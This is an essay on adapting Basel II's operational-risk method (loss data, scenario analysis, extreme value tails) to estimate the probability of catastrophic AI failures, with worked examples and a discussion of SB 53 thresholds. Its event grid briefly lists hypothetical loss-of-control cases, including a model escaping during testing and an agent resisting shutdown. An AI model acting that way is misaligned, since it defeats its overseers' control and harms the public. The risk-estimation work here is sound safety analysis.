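# Using Basel II's operational-risk method to estimate the probability of catastrophic AI failures

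## The Basel II method and the case for applying it to AI

The Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) was an option in Basel II, the mid-2000s international agreement on bank capital. It let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against rare operational disasters, such as a trader who hides ruinous positions or a payment system that fails. A bank sees too few of these disasters to judge their size from its own records, so it had to combine loss records with the judgement of people who knew the business. A regulator had to approve the model before the bank could rely on it.

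Estimating the probability of a catastrophic AI failure poses a similar problem. The phrase usually means an event in which an advanced AI system, through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control, does far more harm than ordinary accidents do. No such event has happened so far. Many of the people best placed to judge the danger work for the developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, so outsiders need a way to check their claims.

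### Bank capital and operational risk

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries established the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1975. By the time of Basel II, it included supervisors and central bankers from thirteen countries (Basel Committee, 2006). Allen (2024), in *Reinventing Operational Risk Regulation for a World of Climate Change*, traces the Committee's origin to the failure of the German Bankhaus Herstatt, which persuaded policymakers that bank supervision had to be more consistent across borders. The Committee writes standards, and national authorities turn them into binding rules.

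Most of those standards concern capital. A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is roughly its capital. If a bank with €100 billion of assets and €8 billion of capital loses €5 billion, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the depositors are safe, but if it loses €10 billion, others must bear the remaining €2 billion. Capital rules require a minimum amount of capital, which rises with the bank's measured risk. Allen points out that this gives banks an incentive to keep the measurement low.

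The first Basel accord, of 1988, dealt mainly with credit risk, the danger that borrowers don't repay. It did not cover operational risk, a term bankers hardly used. In 1995 the unauthorised trades of one employee, Nick Leeson, brought down Barings Bank. *Extremes in operational risk management* (2001) names Barings, along with the losses at the hedge fund LTCM and the trading house Sumitomo, as the events that led the Basel Committee to propose a separate capital charge for operational risk. Banks also had their own reasons to take an interest, since financial institutions had suffered more than 100 losses above $100 million, according to de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan.

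Basel II defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. Legal risk is inside the definition; strategic and reputational risk are outside it. The Committee sorted the losses into seven types:

- internal fraud, in which at least one member of staff takes part
- external fraud, which outsiders commit alone
- breaches of employment law or of workplace safety rules
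- "clients, products and business practices", such as selling customers unsuitable products
- damage to buildings and other physical assets
- failed computer systems and other interruptions to business
- errors in process management, such as a payment entered wrongly

The detailed examples under these headings include model errors, hacking damage and software failure, so a bank whose own AI system went wrong could have recorded the loss under one of them. Allen, following the accounting scholar Michael Power, calls operational risk a grab-bag of whatever was not counted as credit or market risk. She also notes that an early working paper of the Committee excluded systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads from one bank to the rest. The same exclusion would leave out much of what people worry about with AI.

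Banks could set the charge in one of three ways. Under the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank took its gross income for the last three years, left out any year with a zero or negative figure, and held 15% of the average of the rest. An average income of €10 billion meant €1.5 billion of capital. The Standardised Approach divided the bank into eight business lines and applied a percentage to the income of each, from 12% for retail banking to 18% for trading. Both approaches used income as a proxy for risk, so a careless bank and a careful one with the same business and income held the same amount. The AMA, the third and most demanding option, was the only one that used the bank's own loss experience in the calculation. The Committee encouraged banks to move towards the AMA, and a bank that had adopted it needed its supervisor's permission to return to a simpler approach. Bank regulators have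 since withdrawn the AMA, and *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*, a later Committee standard, replaces all three approaches with a single standardised one.

### What the AMA required

Paragraph 655 of the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006) sets a bank's capital requirement equal to the figure that its internal measurement system produces. The rest of the rules fill a few pages, chiefly paragraphs 664 to 679, and are largely conditions on that system. The Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a chapter of its consolidated rulebook, keeps almost the same wording.

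The system had to use four inputs.

- Internal data are the bank's records of its own operational losses. The bank needed at least five years of them, or three when it first adopted the AMA. They had to cover all its material activities above some minimum loss, for example €10,000, and to include dates, recoveries and a description of causes.
- External data are losses at other institutions, from public reports or pooled industry databases. The Committee wanted them above all where a bank had reason to think itself exposed to infrequent but severe losses. The bank had to settle in advance how it would use them, for instance by scaling a loss to its own size.
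- Scenario analysis is the structured use of expert judgement to estimate the frequency and severity of plausible severe events. Experienced managers and risk specialists supplied "reasoned assessments of plausible severe losses", which the bank could turn into the parameters of a statistical distribution. It also had to use scenarios to explore what would happen if several disasters struck together.
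- Business environment and internal control factors are indicators that the risk is changing: more complex activities, a growing volume of business, better or worse controls. They were there to make the estimate look forward, since loss records only look back.

Basel II set no weights for the four elements. A bank had to justify its own weighting, document it and avoid counting the same evidence twice. The Committee recognised in paragraph 669 that loss data alone could give an unreliable answer where severe losses were possible and the bank had observed few of them. In such cases, scenario analysis and the control factors "may play a more dominant role". This provision makes the method interesting for AI, where there are even fewer severe events on record.

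The figure itself had to meet a standard "comparable to" the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, the same level as for credit risk. Write S for the bank's total operational loss in a year. The 99.9th percentile is the amount q for which

P(S > q) = 0.001,

so the model expects a worse year only once in a thousand. Capital had to cover the expected loss, which is the mean of S, plus the unexpected loss, which is the distance from the mean up to q. The two add up to q. Suppose a model gives a mean of €50 million and a 99.9th percentile of €900 million. The bank holds €900 million, or €850 million if it can show that it has already provided for the expected €50 million. Insurance could lower the charge by up to a fifth.

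A bank usually had several such figures, one for each kind of loss or part of the business. By default it had to add them up, which in effect assumes that all the worst years coincide. It could use lower correlations only if it satisfied the supervisor that they were sound and that it had allowed for uncertainty about them, particularly in periods of stress.

The supervisor monitored a bank's model for a period before approving it for regulatory use. The bank needed an independent risk function responsible for the model's design, and auditors had to review both that function and the business units. Auditors and supervisors needed easy access to the model's specifications and parameters whenever they judged it necessary. The bank also had to use the results in its daily management, which made it harder to keep one model for the regulator and another for itself.

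Basel II let each bank choose, subject to approval, how to capture potentially severe losses in the tail, the far end of the distribution. Paragraph 667 states that "the Committee is not specifying the approach or distributional assumptions" behind the measure. A bank had to use scenario analysis and demonstrate that its approach captured these tail losses. It did not have to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond those observed, although accounts of Basel II sometimes say it did. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)*, which draws on a 2008 data collection and on supervisors' observations, describes a range of practices.

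Particular banks and researchers chose to use extreme value theory. *Extremes in operational risk management* offered a model for extreme losses while the charge was still a proposal. Jobst, in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, combined the theory with another heavy-tailed family, the g-and-h distribution. El-Gamal, Inanoglu and Stengel (2006), in *Multivariate Estimation for Operational Risk with Judicious Use of Extreme Value Theory*, found that the choice greatly affected their capital estimates for bank losses from a 2004 data collection. The estimates were unacceptably low without the theory and unacceptably high when it was applied to everything. The researchers therefore set aside clear outliers for scenario analysis and then used the theory only where the data warranted it.

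Basel II's rules for banks don't require losses to meet the conditions of a particular statistical theorem, so applying the method to AI doesn't require AI incidents to meet them either. But this flexibility also gives modellers a lot of discretion, and a modeller who wants a low estimate can use it to get one.

### The case for applying it to AI

There is precedent for applying the method outside banking. *Assessment of strategies for evaluating extreme risks* (2007), an Australian report, considered bank operational risk alongside cases such as fire blight, a plant disease, in New Zealand apples. *Evaluating extreme risks in invasion ecology* (Franklin et al., 2008) recommended an "advocacy model" like that of Basel II for judging the risk that trade brings in invasive pests and pathogens. The model is inspired by legal procedure and allows people to present diverse evidence, which is then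 evaluated. In a later talk, *Data free statistics*, Franklin (2010) described the bank and quarantine regimes as having "formal processes for using small data sets to keep expert opinion honest". Keeping expert opinion honest is about the most one could ask of the method for AI, and it is a more modest aim than producing a correct probability.

The case for applying the method to AI rests on three partial similarities. Severe events are rare in both fields, but banks had about a hundred very large losses across the industry to study. AI has had many small incidents and no catastrophe, so any estimate must extrapolate further. Franklin's talk discusses a related difficulty, the "reference class problem" of deciding which past cases count as statistics for the present one. A bank could compare itself with other banks, but it is much less clear what to compare with an AI system that escapes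 its developer's control.

In both fields, insiders also know more than outsiders. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) identify this gap as one source of uncertainty about AI risk, giving the example that external researchers lack access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Basel II addressed this gap in banking by requiring banks to model their own risk and open their models to inspection.

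The outside authority is the least complete of the three. Bank supervisors could reject a bank's model, and the bank then had to hold an amount of capital set by a formula. In AI, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, but Touzet and colleagues leave open who should require such modelling, who should audit it and whether the results should be public.

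Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of rare disasters by building up the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Their method needs a system made of parts that people designed and can test one at a time. Developers instead train AI models by fitting enormous numbers of free variables to data, and Touzet and colleagues stress that this produces no blueprint of the internal logic. The case for borrowing from banks is that a bank isn't a designed machine either, and the AMA works from events and informed judgement without requiring a complete account of how the bank functions inside.

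Allen argues that the bank rules suit fraud and clerical error much better than failures of complex technical systems, where a small fault can cascade in ways nobody can predict. Following the economist Frank Knight, she calls this uncertainty rather than risk, because the probabilities, and sometimes the possible outcomes, are unknown. For such failures she would rely less on capital requirements based on measured risk and more on plain equity buffers, supervision, and the study of near misses, events that could have caused severe harm but did not. AI catastrophes look more like these cascades than like embezzlement, so her criticism is also relevant to applying the method to AI. It applies most strongly to the percentile, since she wants more scenario analysis and supervision.

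Another objection is that some fields do not accept probability estimates for their worst cases. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight, for example, does not certify a boat on a probabilistic assessment, because nobody can verify one. Touzet and colleagues want comparable guarantees for the most severe AI risks, but concede that developers can't yet provide them because current AI systems do not permit that kind of proof. Until developers can, people who reject a disputed estimate will often rely on an unstated one in practice.

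### Who has proposed which part

Several AI researchers have adopted parts of the method, sometimes without referring to banking. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, written mostly at SaferAI, comes closest to the method's institutional arrangements. Under one option it proposes, regulators require developers to model their systems' risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance threshold set in advance. Its short passage on finance mentions that banks quantify operational risk with the loss distribution approach, which combines the frequency and size of losses, but the paper doesn't propose using the AMA for AI.

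*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) corresponds to scenario analysis. It sets out six steps for breaking a path from a hazard to real harm into measurable stages and giving each stage a number, and applies them to cyberattacks that AI makes easier. It begins by criticizing developers' own safety frameworks for concentrating on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. These thresholds don't estimate how likely harm is.

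The mathematical core appears in *Dark Speculation* (2025), which treats catastrophic AI loss as a number of events N(t) up to time t, each with a size Z. The total is then

S(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

which is the same structure as the loss distribution approach. In its simplest case the sizes follow an exponential distribution, under which very large losses are extremely rare. Bank modellers found much heavier tails than that in operational losses, and it would be odd to assume lighter ones for AI. *Dark Speculation* also insists on a precondition that is easy to skip: before anyone can fit a distribution, somebody has to specify what the loss would be if the event occurred. Its answer is to join the calculation to qualitative scenarios.

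No published source seems to propose combining a developer's own model, the four inputs, a demanding tail standard and a regulator's approval that carries consequences. The table shows what each part of the AMA would become for AI. The roles of developer and regulator and the tolerance threshold follow Touzet and colleagues, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also supports the scenario row. The remaining rows are extrapolations from the bank rules.

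| Under the AMA | For AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Developer | Fair; other companies may deploy or alter the developer's system |
| Supervisor who can refuse the model | Regulator with the same power | **Weak**: who would hold that power is unsettled |
| Operational loss event | AI incident or near miss | **Weak**: many incidents have no price, and none is a catastrophe |
| Loss in money to the bank | Deaths, damage and other harm, largely to outsiders | **Weak**: most of the harm never reaches the developer's accounts |
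| Internal data | The developer's records of incidents, tests and monitoring | Fair, if the developer keeps them and shows them |
| External data | Incidents at other developers and in public reports | Fair; scaling from one system to a more capable one takes guesswork |
| Scenario analysis by managers and risk specialists | Expert panel working through paths to harm | Good, apart from the experts' stake in the answer |
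| Business environment and control factors | Capability test results, safeguards, security, extent of use | Good in form; turning a test score into a probability takes judgement |
| 99.9th percentile of one year's loss | Probability that harm passes a stated level in a stated period | **Weak**: the systems may change greatly within the period |
| Capital | Insurance, a financial reserve, limits on deployment or a tolerance threshold | **Weak**: money cannot make good a catastrophe |

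The question changes in the percentile row. Basel II fixed the probability at one year in a thousand and required banks to estimate the loss q that would be exceeded with that probability. People who worry about AI catastrophes mostly want to choose a level of harm h and estimate the probability of exceeding it, P(S > h), which can be read from the same distribution. A government also need not keep the one-in-a-thousand figure. The Committee took it from credit risk as a standard for banks, and a society might well want a far stricter one for harm to millions of people.

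Capital is the hardest part to replace because it served two purposes. It absorbed losses, and it made risk expensive, which the Committee intended as an incentive to manage operations better. No developer could cover most of the losses from a catastrophe, but the incentive could be kept in another form, for example an insurance premium that rises with the estimated probability, or a refusal to permit deployment when the estimate is above a certain level. Either would give developers the same motive that banks had to prefer a low estimate. Developers would also lack the years of recorded losses against which a bank could check its managers' opinions, because their staff would be judging events that have never occurred.

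## Define the events, the harm scale and the period

A probability of "AI catastrophe" means nothing until somebody fixes what the words refer to. A 1% chance could concern fifty deaths or human extinction, next year or the rest of the century, one company's model or every model in use. Touzet and colleagues adopt a definition that the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick gave in 1981, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A regulator who wants to compare estimates also needs a period and a responsible system. The quantity to estimate is then the probability that

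at least one event of type k, to which system d contributed, does harm greater than h within period T.

People who argue over an estimate without settling k, d, h and T may be answering different questions.

### A grid of events

Banks settled the type of event with a grid. One side listed eight business lines: retail and commercial banking, corporate finance, trading and sales, asset management, retail brokerage, payments, and agency services such as holding securities for clients. The other side listed the seven event types, from internal fraud to process management. An early version appears in the Basel Committee's *QIS 2* (2001), a survey of banks' losses. Each of the 56 cells stood for one kind of trouble in one part of the bank, such as external fraud in retail banking. Peters, Byrnes and Shevchenko (2010), in *Impact of Insurance for Operational Risk*, write the year's loss in cell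 j as Z⁽ʲ⁾ and the bank's total as

Z = Z⁽¹⁾ + Z⁽²⁾ + … + Z⁽⁵⁶⁾,

while noting that a particular bank may use a different number of cells. The sum is correct only if the bank never enters the same loss twice.

The Basel Committee therefore gave banks a decision tree with its questions in a fixed order. The bank first asked whether anyone had meant to defraud it or break the law. If so, the event was internal fraud if a member of staff was involved, and external fraud if not. Questions about physical damage, failed technology and duties to clients came later. A hack that brought down the bank's computers was therefore classed as external fraud, even though the computers had failed.

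Banks also needed to know which incidents counted as a single event. All frauds by one employee within a subcategory counted as one event, as did a series of system failures with the same cause. Two natural hazards within 72 hours were one event unless they struck different areas. When an event affected several business lines, the bank split the loss between them but kept one reference number for the event.

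The grid showed that common events and expensive events were often of different types. In the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), which covers 119 banks, the type called "clients, products and business practices" made up 18% of losses of €20,000 or more by number and 52% by amount. A few firms with very large losses accounted for much of that amount. A bank that only counted its losses would have underestimated this type, and anyone who ranks AI dangers by counting incidents could make the same mistake.

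For AI, *Dark Speculation* gives four example classes of catastrophe: disruption of critical infrastructure, compromise of energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. It also notes that analysts can add up the probabilities of categories only if the categories don't overlap. Its own examples would need revising to meet that condition, since an electricity network is both critical infrastructure and an energy system. The grid below is an extrapolation from the banks' version. Its rows separate the ways harm arises, and its columns record where the AI system was running, because a developer has less control over a copy on someone else's computers than over one on its own computers.

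| Event type | Inside the developer | Through the developer's service | In copies outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons | An employee uses an unreleased model to help make a biological weapon | A customer gets past the safeguards and does the same | A group strips the safeguards from a downloaded model |
| Cyberattack | An insider turns a model on outside computers | Criminals use the service to shut down hospitals | A state runs a stolen model against a power grid |
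| Loss of control | A model under test escapes and damages outside systems | An agent working for a customer resists shutdown and does harm | A copy keeps acting on rented computers with nobody directing it |
| Failure of dependent infrastructure | A fault in the developer's computers cuts off services that rely on them | A faulty update makes thousands of clinics give wrong doses | Many companies' copies fail on the same unusual input |

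Without a decision tree, these rows also overlap. If an AI agent escapes its operator, breaks into a utility's computers and blacks out a region, the event fits three of the four rows. One workable order is to ask first whether the system was acting outside its operators' control, then whether a person used it to make a weapon of mass destruction, then whether a person used it to attack computers, and last whether a service failed by accident. Under this order, the blackout counts as loss of control. If the question about computer attacks came first and covered attacks without a human attacker, the same event would count as a cyberattack. That would lower the estimate for loss of control without changing the danger, so whoever runs the estimate has to publish the order before collecting any numbers.

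### How much harm counts

One legal threshold already exists. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, has it, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
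- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

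The thresholds came out of the legislative process. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, twice the final figure. The property threshold was already $1 billion.

The law covers the first and third rows of the grid fairly well. It leaves out much of the second, because a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through a cyberattack is providing human oversight. It also leaves out most of the fourth, because a malfunction that kills sixty patients involves no weapon, crime or escape. A developer could therefore report a low catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, while its customers faced a considerable risk of accidents that kill many people.

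The law needs a rule for what counts as a "single incident", like the one banks had, but its list of definitions doesn't include one. Suppose a fault in a medical model kills 30 people in each of five hospital groups over several months. Under the banks' common-cause rule, this is one event with 150 deaths, well above the threshold of 50. If each hospital group is counted separately, there are five events, all below the threshold. The law also applies its threshold to each incident, whereas S in the loss distribution approach is the total for the year. Twenty unrelated accidents with three deaths each would bring the annual total to 60, but no single incident would come near 50. A model of S therefore has to keep the size of each event if it is used to estimate both the annual total and the chance that a single incident crosses the threshold.

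The choice of threshold can change the estimated probability by orders of magnitude. Two experts might agree that there is a 1% chance next year of an AI event that kills more than 50 people, but one might think the probability falls to a third each time the death toll rises tenfold, while the other thinks it falls to a tenth.

| Deaths exceed | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1% |
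| 5,000 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 500,000 | 0.012% | 0.0001% |

The two look identical at the California threshold but differ by a factor of more than a hundred at half a million deaths. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a panel should estimate probabilities at several levels of harm. A 2026 Delphi study, in which experts revised their answers over successive rounds, used a graded severity scale.

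The method also needs a second, much lower threshold for recording incidents, which for banks was about €10,000. According to the Basel Committee, the typical bank's scenarios in the 2008 exercise implied a loss above €194 million once in a thousand years. That is almost 20,000 times the recording threshold, and banks needed the many small losses in between to estimate how likely the large ones were. A developer that recorded only incidents with more than 50 casualties would have no data.

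Money is a poor common scale for harm that falls mostly on outsiders. Banks recorded only their own out-of-pocket costs, not lost revenue. California's law avoids putting a price on life by using two separate thresholds, either of which is enough, and an estimate could likewise report deaths and property damage separately.

### Per year, per release, per developer

Basel II set the period at one year and made the bank the responsible party. For AI, an analyst could state the same risk in at least four units, each suited to a different purpose. An annual figure allows comparison with other dangers. A figure per model release matches the decision a developer or regulator has to make. A figure per developer identifies who should act to reduce the risk. The public mostly cares about the figure for the whole industry.

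Conversion between them takes assumptions. Suppose each of five developers has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

Ten years contain fifty such developer-years. If the rate also stays constant, the chance over the decade is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

or about 5%. A danger that looks negligible in one company's annual report is then a one-in-twenty chance for everybody else.

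The failures are probably not independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. If all five systems always failed together, the industry's probability of a catastrophe would be only 0.1% a year, but each catastrophe would involve all five.

The assumption of a constant rate matters far more for the ten-year figure. If the industry's annual risk starts at 0.5% and grows by half each year, as more capable models go into wider use, the chance over ten years is about 45%. If better safeguards halve the risk each year instead, the chance is about 1%. Both forecasts start from the same first-year estimate as the constant-rate forecast. Because an expert's one-year figure reveals very little about the decade, a panel that wants a ten-year figure should ask for it directly, along with the path of AI progress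 the expert assumes.

Measuring risk per release raises a different problem, because developers decide what counts as a release. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own published framework describes how the developer judges whether a modification is substantial (see the copy of the law in AGORA). A limit of 0.05% per release would allow a developer with ten releases a year to run an annual risk of about 0.5%. Splitting one large upgrade into several small ones would also make each look safer. Harm can also occur long after a release or before it, since an old model may remain in use for years and a new one can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. Per-release limits therefore need an annual figure as well.

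Banks also measured losses relative to their volume of business, using indicators such as the number of transactions or employees, which the Basel Committee called exposure indicators. The typical bank in the 2008 exercise had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more a year for each billion euros of assets. A comparable figure for AI would be the number of incidents per million hours of work by AI agents. It would distinguish a system that is becoming more dangerous from one that is only being used more.

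Developers need to settle how to assign responsibility before anyone adds up their estimates, because two companies' models can contribute to the same disaster. SB 53 covers harm to which a model materially contributed, so each company would be right to include the disaster in its own estimate, but the sum would count it twice. A possible remedy, based on the banks' shared reference number, is to record the event once and list every system involved. Banks in the 2001 survey also had to include losses from work they had outsourced. By analogy, a developer would include harm done through other companies' products built on its model.

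### Events nobody has imagined

Even a complete set of definitions covers only events that somebody can describe. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those known to God alone (*solus Deus scit*). An event moves from the third category to the second when somebody imagines it, and then to the first if it happens, but it never moves back. The scheme assumes that people record each imagined event in enough detail for others to assess it, and that nobody forgets it.

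The third category gets no probability because analysts can only assign numbers to events they can state and tell apart, and nobody has listed the events in this category. This goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, in which the events are known but their odds are not. Drug regulators rarely face this problem to the same degree. They may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and where to look for it. *Dark Speculation* adds that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

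In this scheme, nearly all catastrophic AI events fall in the second or third category. Work on the second can be very concrete. *Dark Speculation* takes as its model a request that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sent to insurers. The request described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, and insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. No such attack has taken place, but the description was exact enough for them to calculate those losses.

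That precision helps a panel estimate the size of the loss much more than its probability. The chance of a bomb on that corner on that morning is practically zero, and knowing this barely helps to estimate the chance of a radiological attack on some city in some year. A cell of the grid has to cover every variation of its scenarios, so a panel should use detailed stories to judge severity and then estimate the probability for the whole cell.

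If an unforeseen accident happens, the decision tree can probably assign it to a broad row such as "loss of control". But experts who estimate that row beforehand will mostly think of the ways of losing control that they already know about. A fifth row called "other" has the same weakness, because any number in it would be a guess about how incomplete the list is. So even if the estimates for the imagined events are right, their combined probability is too low for catastrophe as a whole. More speculation can narrow this gap but cannot close it. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that anticipating all the plausible paths to extreme risk is difficult. *Dark Speculation* calls it impossible, and proposes to keep writing new scenarios and revise the estimate after each one.

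### Why one in a thousand is a banker's number

The reasons behind Basel II's acceptable probability of bank failure don't support using the same figure for AI catastrophes. The figure is a compromise between the cost of failed banks and the cost of idle capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), written about the credit-risk rules from which operational risk took its standard, starts from the frequency of bank insolvencies that supervisors are willing to accept. A bank could in principle hold enough capital to survive the loss of every loan, but that would be "economically inefficient", because the money could earn more elsewhere.

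The Committee also chose a high figure partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates, and because some of what counted as capital absorbed losses less well than the rest, so 99.9% does not simply reflect how many failures society would tolerate. *99.9% – really?*, a Bank of Finland paper on credit risk, estimates that the capital able to absorb losses was enough with a probability of only 95% to 99%, which allows failures as often as once in twenty years. *Key compromises made on op risk*, a trade-press report, quotes Roger Cole, a Federal Reserve official who helped draft Basel II, calling 99.9% "a soft standard" for operational risk.

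A percentile also doesn't measure how severe the losses beyond it could be. That is tolerable for a bank's shareholders, because once losses have used up the capital, the bank is insolvent and further losses don't affect them. For the public, the size of the harm matters most. A 0.1% annual chance of an event that kills 60 people amounts to 0.06 expected deaths a year, whereas the same chance of an event that kills ten million amounts to 10,000. Other institutions can take over a failed bank's business and repay its depositors, but nobody can compensate people killed by an AI failure, most of whom would have had no say in the risk or share of the profit.

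What probability of mass death to accept, and in exchange for what benefits, is a political choice, so Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers. California's SB 53 specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but it sets neither a period nor a maximum acceptable probability.

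## Fit the tail of the loss distribution from incident data

Once a bank had sorted its losses into cells, its modellers had to turn the records in each cell into a probability distribution for the next year's total. Basel II let them choose the technique. The most popular choice, according to Böcker and Klüppelberg's *Operational VaR*, was the loss distribution approach. The idea comes from insurance, where Filip Lundberg began working out the theory in 1903.

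### A random number of losses of random size

Let N be the number of losses in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on their sizes. The year's total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

Modellers usually give N a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, then

P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

With λ = 20, about 95% of years have between 12 and 29 losses. The size of each loss comes from a second distribution, the severity distribution. The standard version of the model assumes that this distribution is the same for every loss, and that a loss's size doesn't depend on the other losses or on how many there are.

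*Loss Distribution Approach for operational risk* (Frachot, Georges and Roncalli, 2001) described the method for banks while Basel II was still a proposal. *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2011) explains that banks fitted separate distributions to the number of losses, N, and the size of each loss, X, rather than one to the annual totals, so that they could adjust for changes in each separately. For example, a company has more losses as it grows, while inflation makes each loss larger. The same separation would help with AI. Twice as many agents doing the same work should roughly double N, whereas giving each agent access to more bank accounts would mainly affect X.

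The distribution of S usually has no exact formula, so modellers simulate it. A computer draws a value of N, draws that many losses, adds them up and repeats this a million times or so. The 99.9th percentile is the total that one run in a thousand exceeds.

A shortcut exists when the severity distribution is heavy-tailed, which here means that the chance of a larger loss falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For most such distributions, including all the common ones, a terrible year is nearly always a year with one enormous loss, not a year with an unusual number of moderate ones. For large x, therefore,

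P(S > x) ≈ λ · P(X > x).

This is the single-loss approximation. To find the 99.9th percentile q, we set the left side to 0.001 and solve P(X > q) = 0.001/λ. Böcker and Klüppelberg conclude from it that the modeller needs only the average number of losses, not the full distribution of N, and only the far end of the severity distribution. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in estimating the tail, where there are the fewest data.

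### The theorem behind the tail

A modeller who has seen losses up to $50 million needs some reason to draw one curve rather than another out to $50 billion. Extreme value theory supplies a reason in the form of a theorem that Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. Scarrott and MacDonald (2012), in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*, summarise it. Take independent losses from one distribution, choose a threshold u, and look only at the amounts by which losses exceed u. If these excesses, suitably rescaled, settle into any stable shape as u rises, that shape is a generalized Pareto distribution. For a loss x above the threshold,

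P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the curve sideways. The tail index ξ controls how quickly the tail thins out:

- If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum, at u − σ/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x−u)/σ), the exponential distribution.
- If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. Far out, doubling the loss divides its probability by 2^(1/ξ), so that at ξ = 0.5 the probability falls to a quarter and at ξ = 1 only to a half.

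When ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite. Each loss is still finite, but the average of the recorded losses never converges, because eventually a new loss is large enough to raise it substantially.

The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, so it doesn't determine where to put the threshold in a particular set of data. A threshold that is too low lets ordinary losses distort the fit, while one that is too high leaves too few losses for a stable estimate. Modellers commonly plot, for each possible threshold, the average amount by which the losses above it exceed it. Once the generalized Pareto distribution fits, the plot should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the modeller picks the lowest threshold from which it looks straight. This method has no theoretical basis when ξ ≥ 1, because the distribution's mean is then infinite.

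Scarrott and MacDonald use daily rainfall at Fort Collins to show how much the fitted tail can depend on a judgement about the threshold. A threshold of 0.395 inches leaves more than 1,000 wet days and gives ξ = 0.21, a power-law tail. A threshold of 1.2 inches leaves 138 days and gives ξ = 0.003, a practically exponential tail. Both thresholds are consistent with the usual guidelines. Incident reports are also far less reliable than rain gauge readings.

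Bank losses have much heavier tails than rainfall. Moscadelli analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks in *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004). Böcker and Klüppelberg report that his estimates of ξ ran from about 0.6 to 1.5, so some were above 1, where the mean loss is infinite.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of AI incident causes an average of 20 losses a year above $1 million, and that the excesses over $1 million follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale of $2 million. What is the 99.9th percentile of a year's total?

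With 20 losses a year, the single-loss approximation looks for the amount that any one loss exceeds with probability 0.001/20, or one in 20,000. Setting the generalized Pareto formula equal to 1/20,000 and solving for the loss gives

q = u + (σ/ξ)(20,000^ξ − 1).

All values of q here are in millions of dollars. If ξ = 0.8, then 20,000^0.8 is about 2,759, and q = 1 + 2.5 × 2,758 ≈ 6,900. If ξ = 1.0, then q = 1 + 2 × 19,999 ≈ 40,000. If ξ = 1.2, then 20,000^1.2 is about 145,000, and q is about 242,000. The table gives other results from the same three curves.

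| | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.0 | ξ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the losses exceed | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $3.2 million |
| One loss in ten exceeds | $14 million | $19 million | $26 million |
| Mean loss | $11 million | infinite | infinite |
| 99.9th percentile of the year's total | $6.9 billion | $40 billion | $242 billion |
| Annual chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1.1% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| Annual chance of a loss above $100 billion | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

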